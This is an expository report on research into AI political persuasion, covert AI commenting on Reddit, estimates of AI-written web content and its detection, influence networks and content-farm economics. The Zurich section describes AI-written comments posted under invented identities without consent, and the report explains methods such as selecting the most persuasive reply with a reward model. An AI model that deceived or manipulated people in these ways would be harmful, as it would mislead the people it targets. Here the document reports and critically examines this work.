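Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these experiments, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political positions. The participants, British adults from the paid survey site Prolific, rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. Conversations averaged seven rounds and nine minutes, although participants could collect their fee after two rounds.

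The 76,977 reported participants were 42,357 different people, some of whom joined more than one of the three studies. The number of persuasive conversations was higher, at more than 91,000, because the first study included two per participant.

The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between the group that talked with the chatbot and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A chatbot told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.34 points on the rating scale, which does not mean that 8% of people changed sides. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points, a gain of about 2.3 points, or 27%. The study's best-known numbers are relative gains like this one, which look much smaller in points.

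| Change | Effect without it, in points | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |
| A second model choosing the replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| A second model choosing the replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
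| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

According to the study's abstract, post-training (further training after a model has learned to produce text) increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. That figure probably refers to Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues report in their preprint that its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which equals or exceeds that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

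This gain came from reward modelling. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how strongly a reply would persuade the participant. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the trained GPT-4o picked the one with the highest predicted effect. Training the models only to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations produced no significant gain.

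Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Their own system only partly supports this. The small model ran independently, but a commercial model chose its replies. They had trained that commercial model through OpenAI's service, with data from tens of thousands of paid conversations. A propagandist would have to find substitutes for both the commercial model and the data.

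Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, whether the researchers put personal details in the prompt or used them in training. It had a larger effect in an earlier trial, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which participants debated either a person or the model. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's (2026) summary in *How Far Did They Go?*, the model changed attitudes more than human opponents did when it had personal information, and its advantage shrank without it. Hackenburg's sample is far larger, and the 0.43-point estimate is precise enough to rule out a large average benefit from the methods tested.

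#### Persuasion and accuracy

The conditions that persuaded people most also tended to include the most checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across the eight prompting strategies, the correlation between the number of claims and the size of the effect was 0.77, but the 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99 is consistent with anything from a weak to a nearly perfect relationship. Storytelling, moral appeals and other psychological techniques were less persuasive than facts, at least when a model used them.

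The researchers extracted 466,769 claims and had another AI model with web search rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the proportion fell in the most persuasive settings. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With the other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

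The study suggests that false claims appear because the model has run out of true ones, not because they are more striking and therefore more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A company that wants to persuade people therefore does not have to ask for lies, because asking for as much evidence as possible will produce some falsehoods anyway. David Rand, a senior author, also warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims can mislead through what they leave out.

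To estimate the potential effect of combining every technique, Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations moved participants by 15.9 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

In the follow-up to the first study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. That is durable for a nine-minute conversation, although most of the change had disappeared.

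### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

A companion study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* on the same day, tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale and that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

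The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on people who already supported their candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections, averaging around ten points, according to a magazine story republished by Brewminate. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives samples of about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. The largest shift came in an experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

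| Experiment | Participants | Shift on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| United States, presidential candidates | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 on average, 3.9 for Trump voters talking with the pro-Harris chatbot |
| Canada and Poland, national elections | About 1,500 and 2,100 | About 10 |
| Massachusetts, psychedelics | 500 | More than 10 |

One plausible explanation is that Americans already had firm opinions about Harris and Trump and had heard most of the arguments. Scientific American reports that the views of people who knew less about politics generally shifted more.

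Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But these results are changes in candidate ratings, and a Trump voter whose rating of Harris rises by four points will usually still vote for Trump. The comparison supports Rand's more modest statement that the chatbots moved ratings by a couple of points, "not a huge effect" but more than he would expect from campaign adverts.

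The chatbots were instructed to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate, though those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the study is a poor model of a covert campaign, in which a fake persona joins the discussion and hides both its use of AI and its sponsor.

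### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A user whose view changes can award the commenter a "delta". The Decoder reports 1,783 comments, but the archive that Reddit later allowed the moderators to release contains 1,532.

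Jaidka and Ahmed describe how the system worked. It used three conditions:

- **Generic:** a model answered the post without personal information about its author.
- **Personalised:** another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from earlier posts, and the reply took these into account.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas, wrote in the style that succeeded on the forum.

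For each post, the system generated sixteen replies, used a model to compare them in a tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay. The researchers said they checked every comment for harm before it appeared. According to iAfrica, the researchers' instructions to the models also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the released comments and found first-person claims to an identity in 43% of them. About 65% appealed to personal experience. These tactics fit the definition of manipulation even where the argument was sound, because readers gave weight to experience that the software did not have.

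According to the draft results, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, as measured by deltas, and users never said they suspected that AI had written them. The researchers then decided not to publish and withdrew public access to the draft. The released comments are not labelled by model or condition, so outsiders cannot use them to reconstruct the comparison.

The ratio also might not hold elsewhere. The users who wrote the posts had asked for counter-arguments, which few people on social media do. A delta records what a user said at the time and does not show whether the change of opinion lasted. Each AI comment was the best of sixteen drafts, whereas human commenters on the forum range from careful debaters to people commenting casually. Forum members also objected that some of the users who awarded deltas may have been bots. The experiment does show that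 software could take part in this forum for four months without users exposing it, which the laboratory studies of recognition could only suggest.

Most of the criticism concerned ethics. The moderators objected to the lack of consent, the fake identities and the breach of their rule against AI-generated comments. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said they welcome researchers who approach them beforehand. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group at Cornell University, argued that the experiment had damaged the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking with people. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, quoted in VICE's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

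The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university initially defended the study too, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate, but it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee had told the researchers the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that such recommendations are not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

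### From paid participants to paying clients

The large persuasion effects were measured in paid participants who spent several minutes on a political argument. Most spam, like the French agency's articles, gets far less attention. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe people's willingness to hold such conversations outside a survey as a critical bottleneck.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot service resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, while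 the other two used an ordinary chatbot. One of those two groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 0.069. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, which lets researchers compare results from different scales. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points with the overt conversation and by one point with the stealth chatbot, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

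The main obstacle was getting the message to people. The researchers had chosen basic income because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics story to the service for all three groups, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. The chatbot still mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

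Low exposure explains only part of the difference. After adjusting for participants who never saw the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068, still less than a fifth of the overt one. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. The mentions were also short, with sentences that named basic income totalling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

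Timing also accounts for some of the gap. The survey measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. If the overt effect faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's did in the British experiment, it would be about 0.14 standard deviations, or four times the stealth effect rather than ten.

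Weak models are an unlikely explanation. The service used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had found Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In a separate survey on Prolific, single overt conversations with the two models moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. Such conversations had roughly half that effect on people who had used the service for three months, so paid survey panels may overstate even overt persuasion.

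The experiment may overstate or understate how persuasive such a chatbot would be in ordinary use. Participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than it would normally get. But its instructions were deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained it specifically to persuade. Pushing harder would have been commercially risky, because even this version made users slightly more likely to say that the service was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

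The stealth design also resembles a chatbot provider steering its own customers more than it resembles an influence firm, which usually has no popular assistant to modify. An influence firm could instead sell the overt kind of dialogue through fake accounts, messaging apps or a chatbot linked from an advert. At Anthropic's November 2026 prices for Claude Haiku 5.5, a conversation would cost about a fifth of a cent, or $2,200 per million conversations, if the model wrote seven replies of 300 tokens and processed 11,000 tokens of instructions and earlier messages. Generating twelve candidates for every reply would raise the cost to under three cents per conversation, before any charge for scoring them.

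Finding people to talk to costs far more. If, for illustration, a click on an advert costs 50 cents and one visitor in twenty stays for a full conversation, each conversation costs $10. A client with $50,000 could reach 5,000 people. An immediate effect of 10 points would shrink to about 4 points after a month, or an average of 0.2 points across an electorate of 100,000. That might interest a client in a very close race, but the estimate assumes that people who click on the advert are as open to persuasion as a paid panel, and that a higher rating turns into a vote.

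Fake accounts avoid advertising costs by joining discussions that already have an audience. The Zurich system did this with very little of the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive in surveys, since its 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 threads. An operator who copied it would still need accounts that platforms don't remove and readers who want to argue. The argument about cheap dialogue therefore applies best where people already have a reason to keep talking, as they do with a supposed investment adviser or romantic partner. A fraudster can also profit when almost everyone ignores the first message, because the money from one victim may cover the cost of thousands of failed attempts.

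## Measurements of volume on websites and social media

Researchers estimate how much synthetic content is published by sampling pages or posts and trying to identify the synthetic ones, and the result depends heavily on how they do both. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages in July 2026. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that 33% of English-only pages in August contained text that AI had written or edited. Both teams sampled the same web archive and relied mainly on the same detection model.

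### Sampling, detection software and human review

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so most researchers sample from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. It probably underrepresents pages behind paywalls and logins. Each snapshot also includes many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the share of AI-generated pages is higher among newly published pages than among all pages.

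Some detection programs learn from examples labelled as human-written or AI-written. Both teams used one of these, Open Pangram, which researchers can download. Its developer, Pangram Labs, also sells a more accurate commercial version. Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It measures how easily a language model can predict the text, adjusts for how hard the passage is to predict in general, and flags text that is unusually predictable. It can wrongly flag famous texts that models have memorised. For example, the Binoculars-based system in *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classed a website hosting the Bible as mainly machine-written.

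Even a low rate of false positives matters when little of the sample is AI-written. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 pages, or 2%, are AI-written, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the human-written pages. It would flag 180 AI pages and 196 human ones, 376 in all. The raw count would put the AI share at 3.8%, almost double the true figure, and more than half of the flagged pages would be human-written. If half of the sample were AI-written, the same detector would flag 4,500 AI pages and 100 human ones, giving a slightly low estimate of 46%.

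Researchers can correct the estimate if they know the detector's error rates. Let *q* be the share of pages flagged, *f* the share of human pages wrongly flagged, and *s* the share of AI pages caught. The true share is then

(*q − f*) / (*s − f*),

which gives 2% in the first example. But if the detector actually flagged 3% of human pages and the researcher believed the rate was 2%, the "corrected" estimate would be 3.1%.

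Detectors perform differently on real web pages than on test collections, which makes mistakes of this kind easy to make. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human text in a standard test set as AI-written. On pages archived before 2022, almost none of which could be AI-written, it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from the same period. The researchers used the old pages to estimate false-positive rates for different kinds of page, then used those rates to correct the figures for later pages.

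Undetected AI text is a growing problem. He and Govindan's system classifies a whole site from 15 of its pages, so that correct readings can outweigh occasional mistakes. In the original tests, it wrongly classed about 0.1% of human-written sites as AI-written and missed about 2% of AI-written sites. After the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new test sites. It also missed every test site written by several of the newest models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

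Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test on posts from the new Wix sites and old human-written pages, but He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. Large studies therefore tend to use the detectors that are worst at recognising text from current models, and He and Govindan treat their own figures as lower bounds.

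Human review alone does not solve this, since readers do little better than chance at identifying AI text. Reviewers can look for other evidence, such as nonexistent authors or chatbot error messages left in articles. On one site, He and Govindan found that the car-maintenance guides all began with a stray formatting code that language models produce. Such clues are convincing, but a careful operator removes them, and nobody can inspect millions of pages by hand.

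### NewsGuard's count of AI content farms

The best-known count of AI content farms comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. By March 2026, it had identified 3,006, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and the number was growing by 300 to 500 a month (NewsGuard, 2026). The sites publish in 16 languages, often under generic names such as "Times Business News".

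According to the announcement, a site belongs on the list if it meets three criteria: Pangram's software attributes a substantial portion of its content to AI, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's own tracking page by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, also requires strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. An outlet whose editors check AI drafts but conceal that AI wrote them would meet the first three criteria but not the fourth. The two pages date from the same week and give the same total, so it is unclear which definition the total is based on.

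Neither version of the criteria requires a site to publish falsehoods, so the total measures undisclosed automation rather than misinformation. NewsGuard says these sites often originate false claims, and gives the example of "News 24", which reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel a Super Bowl sponsorship it did not have.

The announcement also introduced a new method, in which Pangram's software finds candidate sites automatically and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false positives. The rate of 300 to 500 new sites a month must be recent, because even if the list had been empty in March 2025, an average of about 250 a month would have been enough to reach 3,006 a year later. NewsGuard attributes the higher rate to accelerating growth in the number of such sites, but a faster way of finding existing sites would produce the same pattern.

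NewsGuard and Pangram both profit from the count. NewsGuard licenses the list to advertisers and platforms, and it launched that product with the announcement. Pangram supplies the detector. Outsiders have to ask NewsGuard for the full list, so they cannot readily check its entries.

NewsGuard's total probably undercounts AI-written sites in general, because it includes only sites that look like news or information outlets. He and Govindan found 10,996 mostly AI-written sites in samples totalling about 135,000, and many of these belonged to ordinary businesses such as plumbers and clinics.

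One owner can also publish a great deal of material. The largest group that He and Govindan traced through a shared advertising account had 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts, over 30 times as many as the French agency's network published. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed every article to a single invented author. The group meets the volume condition for industrial scale and almost certainly the automation condition.

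### Where "half of new articles" comes from

Earlier predictions of AI's share of content across the web were much higher than current measurements. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The same story reported that AI was writing about half of new articles.

That figure comes from Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract readers through search engines. Its report *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* found that AI-generated articles began to outnumber human-written ones in November 2024. The report relied on a single detector, which wrongly classified 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. Axios reported a sample of 65,000 web addresses, but Graphite's page now lists 43,000.

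Graphite has since replaced the study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covers 55,400 articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. It averages the results of three commercial detectors, each with a false-positive rate below 2%. The AI share was 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026, having stayed near 50% for five quarters.

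The sample included only English-language articles and lists of at least 100 words that had a publication date and hidden labels identifying the page as an article to search engines. It excluded social media posts and shop pages. Sites that add such labels probably want search traffic more than most sites do, which may raise the AI share. It is therefore reasonable to say that half of new articles of this kind are AI-generated, but not that half of the web is.

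Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used a broader sample of new pages. They took the earliest saved copy of pages that the Internet Archive first recorded between August 2022 and May 2025, and tested the longest paragraph of each, provided that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of the new pages tested were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

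| Study | What it counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-generated | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, AI-generated or AI-assisted | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, old and new | August 2026 | 33% |
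| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, old and new | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026, mostly AI-written | Early 2026 | 21% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |

The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is too large for the one-month difference to explain. Pew Research Center reported the share of pages that the detector flagged and did not correct for AI text it missed. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram detected about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. If the same rate held for the Pew sample, and the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written pages, the corrected share would be about 13%.

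Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the archive's captures. If the Pew sample had the same proportion of short pages and none of them were AI-written, excluding them would raise the estimate again, to about 22%. Much of the remaining difference may come from the Open Pangram score at which each team flagged a page. The Pew cut-off flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other study. The stricter cut-off probably missed more pages that people wrote and AI edited.

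The two 35% figures are also not independent, because both studies used Pangram detectors and any blind spot could affect both. This weakens the support Pew can draw from Dolezal and colleagues, whose result it cites as broadly in line with its own. Pew's figure also covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which are 10% to 15% of the total and not a random selection. NewsGuard's list, the estimates by Visokay and colleagues, and a third of Graphite's average rely on Pangram's software too. Among the web-wide studies, only He and Govindan's estimate does not depend on it.

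Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has plateaued, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the AI share of all pages has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year after that. A steady share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, because new pages gradually outnumber the old ones. That alone doesn't explain the acceleration, which may come from pages that Graphite excluded.

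### AI-written, false and actually read

None of these percentages measures how much web content is false. Dolezal and colleagues compared the AI share of each month's sample with the rate of factually incorrect statements and found no statistically significant correlation (−0.19). Most American adults in their survey, however, believed they were encountering more false information as AI text spread.

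The result is evidence against the assumption that more AI text must mean more falsehood, but it does not show that AI pages are accurate. The researchers had only 33 monthly samples, too few to rule out a modest connection between AI text and falsehood. They also compared whole months instead of comparing AI pages with human-written ones on the same subject.

The percentages also don't measure readership. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked sites contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. Small businesses, local organisations and personal sites dominate the two lowest tiers, which accounted for about four-fifths of the growth since late 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on American government and university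 ones. Links are only a rough guide to traffic, but they suggest that a random page is more likely to contain AI text than a page that someone visits.

Evidence from search engines is mixed. Graphite reports that AI-generated articles mostly do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and at least one mostly AI-written site appeared in the top ten results for 44% of them. These sites ranked almost as high as others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. The findings may differ because Google filters such sites more strictly than Bing, or because how-to questions favour them. Graphite suspects that AI-generated articles attract less traffic than human-written ones, but neither study measured traffic.

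Newspapers already have readers, so AI text in them is more likely to be seen. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit in which Russell and co-authors examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. That figure does not distinguish articles that a reporter drafted and AI tidied from articles that AI wrote in place of a reporter.

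### Posts on social media

AI-generated text is harder to measure in social media posts than on web pages because many posts are too short for reliable detection, and the same few words can come from a sincere user or from a campaign. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (*PLOS ONE*, November 2026), Grimme therefore estimated whether individual messages were AI-generated, then looked for concentrations of suspicious messages among particular users, topics and periods instead of relying on the estimate for any single post.

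Grimme tested the method by planting messages generated with a GPT model among real posts. The method recovered clear patterns from these artificial campaigns. It also found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in data from the 2024 American presidential election. The first result is stronger because Grimme knew which campaigns were artificial in the test. In the election data, the detector's mistakes could also cluster around a popular topic, and there is no complete record of real campaigns to check against.

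Investigators have identified some AI-run networks directly. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report, describes one that tried to influence the same election with at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts, about 190 per account. According to the report, researchers had thoroughly examined relatively few large campaigns of this kind.

Comparing elections before and after generative AI can also mislead. In *Amplification to Synthesis*, Cho and Yoon (2026) found that between 2016 and 2024, near-identical posts gave way to varied wording and retweets fell from 40% of posts to 0.01%. They considered these changes consistent with AI involvement. But their 2016 sample was 1,063 posts by known Russian trolls, while their 2024 sample was 132,923 posts about the election from a general collection. Ordinary people word their posts differently without AI, and the near-absence of retweets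 probably reflects how the 2024 posts were collected.

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* makes a more consistent comparison by applying the same software to data from 2024, 2025 and 2026. The company trained the software to find accounts on X that promote Russian or Chinese interests while using automation or a false identity. It found 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts for each country, with no major increase over the period, and the accounts' posting fell by half.

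The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts now use a median of six languages, up from two, and more of them stop posting for a long stretch each day, as a person would to sleep. Two Six concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it. However, it did not observe them using AI to translate, and only some of the images were AI-generated.

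Most of the accounts have received little attention despite their better presentation. A typical one received a single like, share or other response for every three to 50 posts. But about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 responses per post, although some of those responses came from other fake accounts.

### How sites can publish more while accounts post less

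Websites that adopted language models seem to have begun publishing faster. He and Govindan studied sites from their Bing results that had been active before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, the Internet Archive captured new pages from the sites that are now mostly AI-written at a median of 2.3 times the earlier rate, compared with 0.7 times for other sites. The difference is large, although Archive captures are an imperfect count of publication and owners who already planned to expand may have been the most likely to adopt AI.

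NewsGuard attributes 358 of the sites on its list, about one in eight, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe. The number of such sites can grow while pro-Russian accounts on X post less, because an extra article and an extra post cost different amounts.

A website owner can keep adding pages without asking a platform's permission, and each page is another chance to appear in search results or earn advertising money. On X, rapid posting is one of the signs used to detect bots. An operator who posts too much risks losing accounts, so it makes sense to spend the savings from AI on images, translation and more lifelike behaviour. The same operator could use AI to fill dozens of websites, then promote them with a smaller number of careful posts.

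The fall on X may also be smaller than it appears. Two Six did not count throwaway accounts created to spread one story, or accounts that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. Mass-produced posts could easily come from either. Its software found about 83% of the accounts it was meant to detect, and about 14% of those it flagged were mistakes. If AI has helped some operators pass as ordinary users, the software may now miss more of their accounts and leave their posts out of the count.

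## Cases of advertising-funded spam and of fraud

Content farms earn a fraction of a cent per page view. Fraudsters earn nothing until a victim pays, but one payment can be worth more than a million page views. Both use generative AI to produce content that attracts people, and some operators combine the two businesses.

### How a content farm works

The owner first needs subjects that people will click on. In Britain, driving licences and pensions have worked well. *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* (Waugh, 2025) describes a false story about new licence rules for drivers over 62 and two about a higher pension age. Malcolm Coles, the publishing consultant who found the stories, believes the owners chose pensions because real newspapers get so many clicks from the subject. Similar sites in France have announced the end of banknotes and a government raid on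 savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine.

The next step is to produce the articles. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French publication Next, has tracked AI-generated news sites since 2024. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), he says that the first ones he found translated articles from outlets such as Politico, or used AI to paraphrase other journalists' work so that nobody could accuse them of duplicating it. More than 40 French media companies filed a legal complaint against one site that copied about 6,000 articles a day. Other articles have no source. Manach describes one search-engine specialist who published thousands of articles a day, some of which repeated an AI-invented claim that supermarkets were selling carcinogenic meat.

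A new site has no regular readers, so it depends on recommendations. Spammers mainly target Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google selects for users of Android phones and its own apps. Coles told Press Gazette that he believes spammers buy lapsed web addresses and relaunch them, presumably because Google's software rates an address with a history as more trustworthy than a new one.

The owner then pastes code from an advertising exchange into the site, and the exchange automatically fills the site's ad spaces. *Funding the Next Generation of Content Farms* (Brewster, Fishman and Xu, 2023) describes one AI-generated article about food with 15 spaces for Google ads.

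Advertising prices give a rough idea of how many readers the owner needs to break even. According to MIT Technology Review's *Junk websites filled with AI-generated text are pulling in money*, advertisers paid an average of $1.21 per thousand programmatic ads in January 2023. If, for illustration, each page shows five ads and the owner receives 60% of what the advertisers pay, a thousand page views earn 5 × $1.21 × 0.6 = $3.63. This lowers the break-even point from the earlier ten views to six for an unchecked two-cent article, and from 2,500 to almost 1,400 for one that a writer produces for $5.

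A site's owner can also afford to publish many articles that fail. In June 2023, World-Today-News.com published about 1,200 articles a day, which at two cents each would cost $24 a day.

| Views in one day | Total page views | Advertising income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every article gets 5 | 6,000 | $22 | –$2 |
| Every article gets 20 | 24,000 | $87 | $63 |
| One article gets 100,000 and the rest get 5 | 105,995 | $385 | $361 |

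In the last row, one article brings in 94% of the money, and the owner does not need to know in advance which one. Paid writers would charge $6,000 for the same output, and the site would need about 1.65 million page views a day to cover that. The example leaves out the costs of hosting, domain names and the owner's time, which matter more for a small site.

### What the sites earn in practice

French audience data suggest that a few sites do very well and most do not. *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) used a panel of 20,000 internet users run by Médiamétrie, an audience measurement company. The study covered 251 AI-generated sites that had appeared among the 1,000 sites Discover recommended most, so they had already succeeded at the hardest step. Even so, panel members visited only 186 of the 231 sites that Médiamétrie could measure.

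In October 2025, the sites together reached 15.7 million people, about a quarter of the French population. A single site with that audience would have ranked eighth among French news sites. But 87% of the sites had fewer than 250,000 visitors that month, while 3% had more than two million. In 77% of cases, visitors had been on a Google page just before, compared with 10% for Meta's services. About three-quarters of daily visitors were 50 or older, which may help explain the stories about pensions.

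Visitors opened 4.36 million pages a day. At $3.63 per thousand, that would bring in about $15,800 a day, or an average of $85 per site. Since a few sites have most of the audience, the estimate fits Manach's statement to Jordaan that some sites earned hundreds or thousands of dollars a day. It also implies that many of the others earn very little.

Manach also told Jordaan that two publishers made over $2 million in three months from one English-language site. That is about $22,000 a day, more than this estimate for all 186 French sites together, so the site must have had an enormous audience or earned far more per view. Manach attributes the earnings to Google's software, which he says treated the long time people spent on a deceptive article as a sign of interest, when they were examining it and writing complaints. The interview includes no accounts or payment records to support the figure.

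Audience figures for Discover also need careful interpretation. Waugh gives estimates of 41 million views for the British driving-licence story and more than ten million for the two pension stories, based on commercial tools that track the feed. Coles describes the people counted as having "been shown something", which may mean only the headline. Waugh puts the owners' income from the stories in the tens of thousands. To earn $20,000 at the rate used here, they would need about 5.5 million page views, so roughly one in nine appearances in the feed would have to lead to a visit. Waugh does not establish that AI wrote these stories. Google replied that its systems keep the vast majority of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover.

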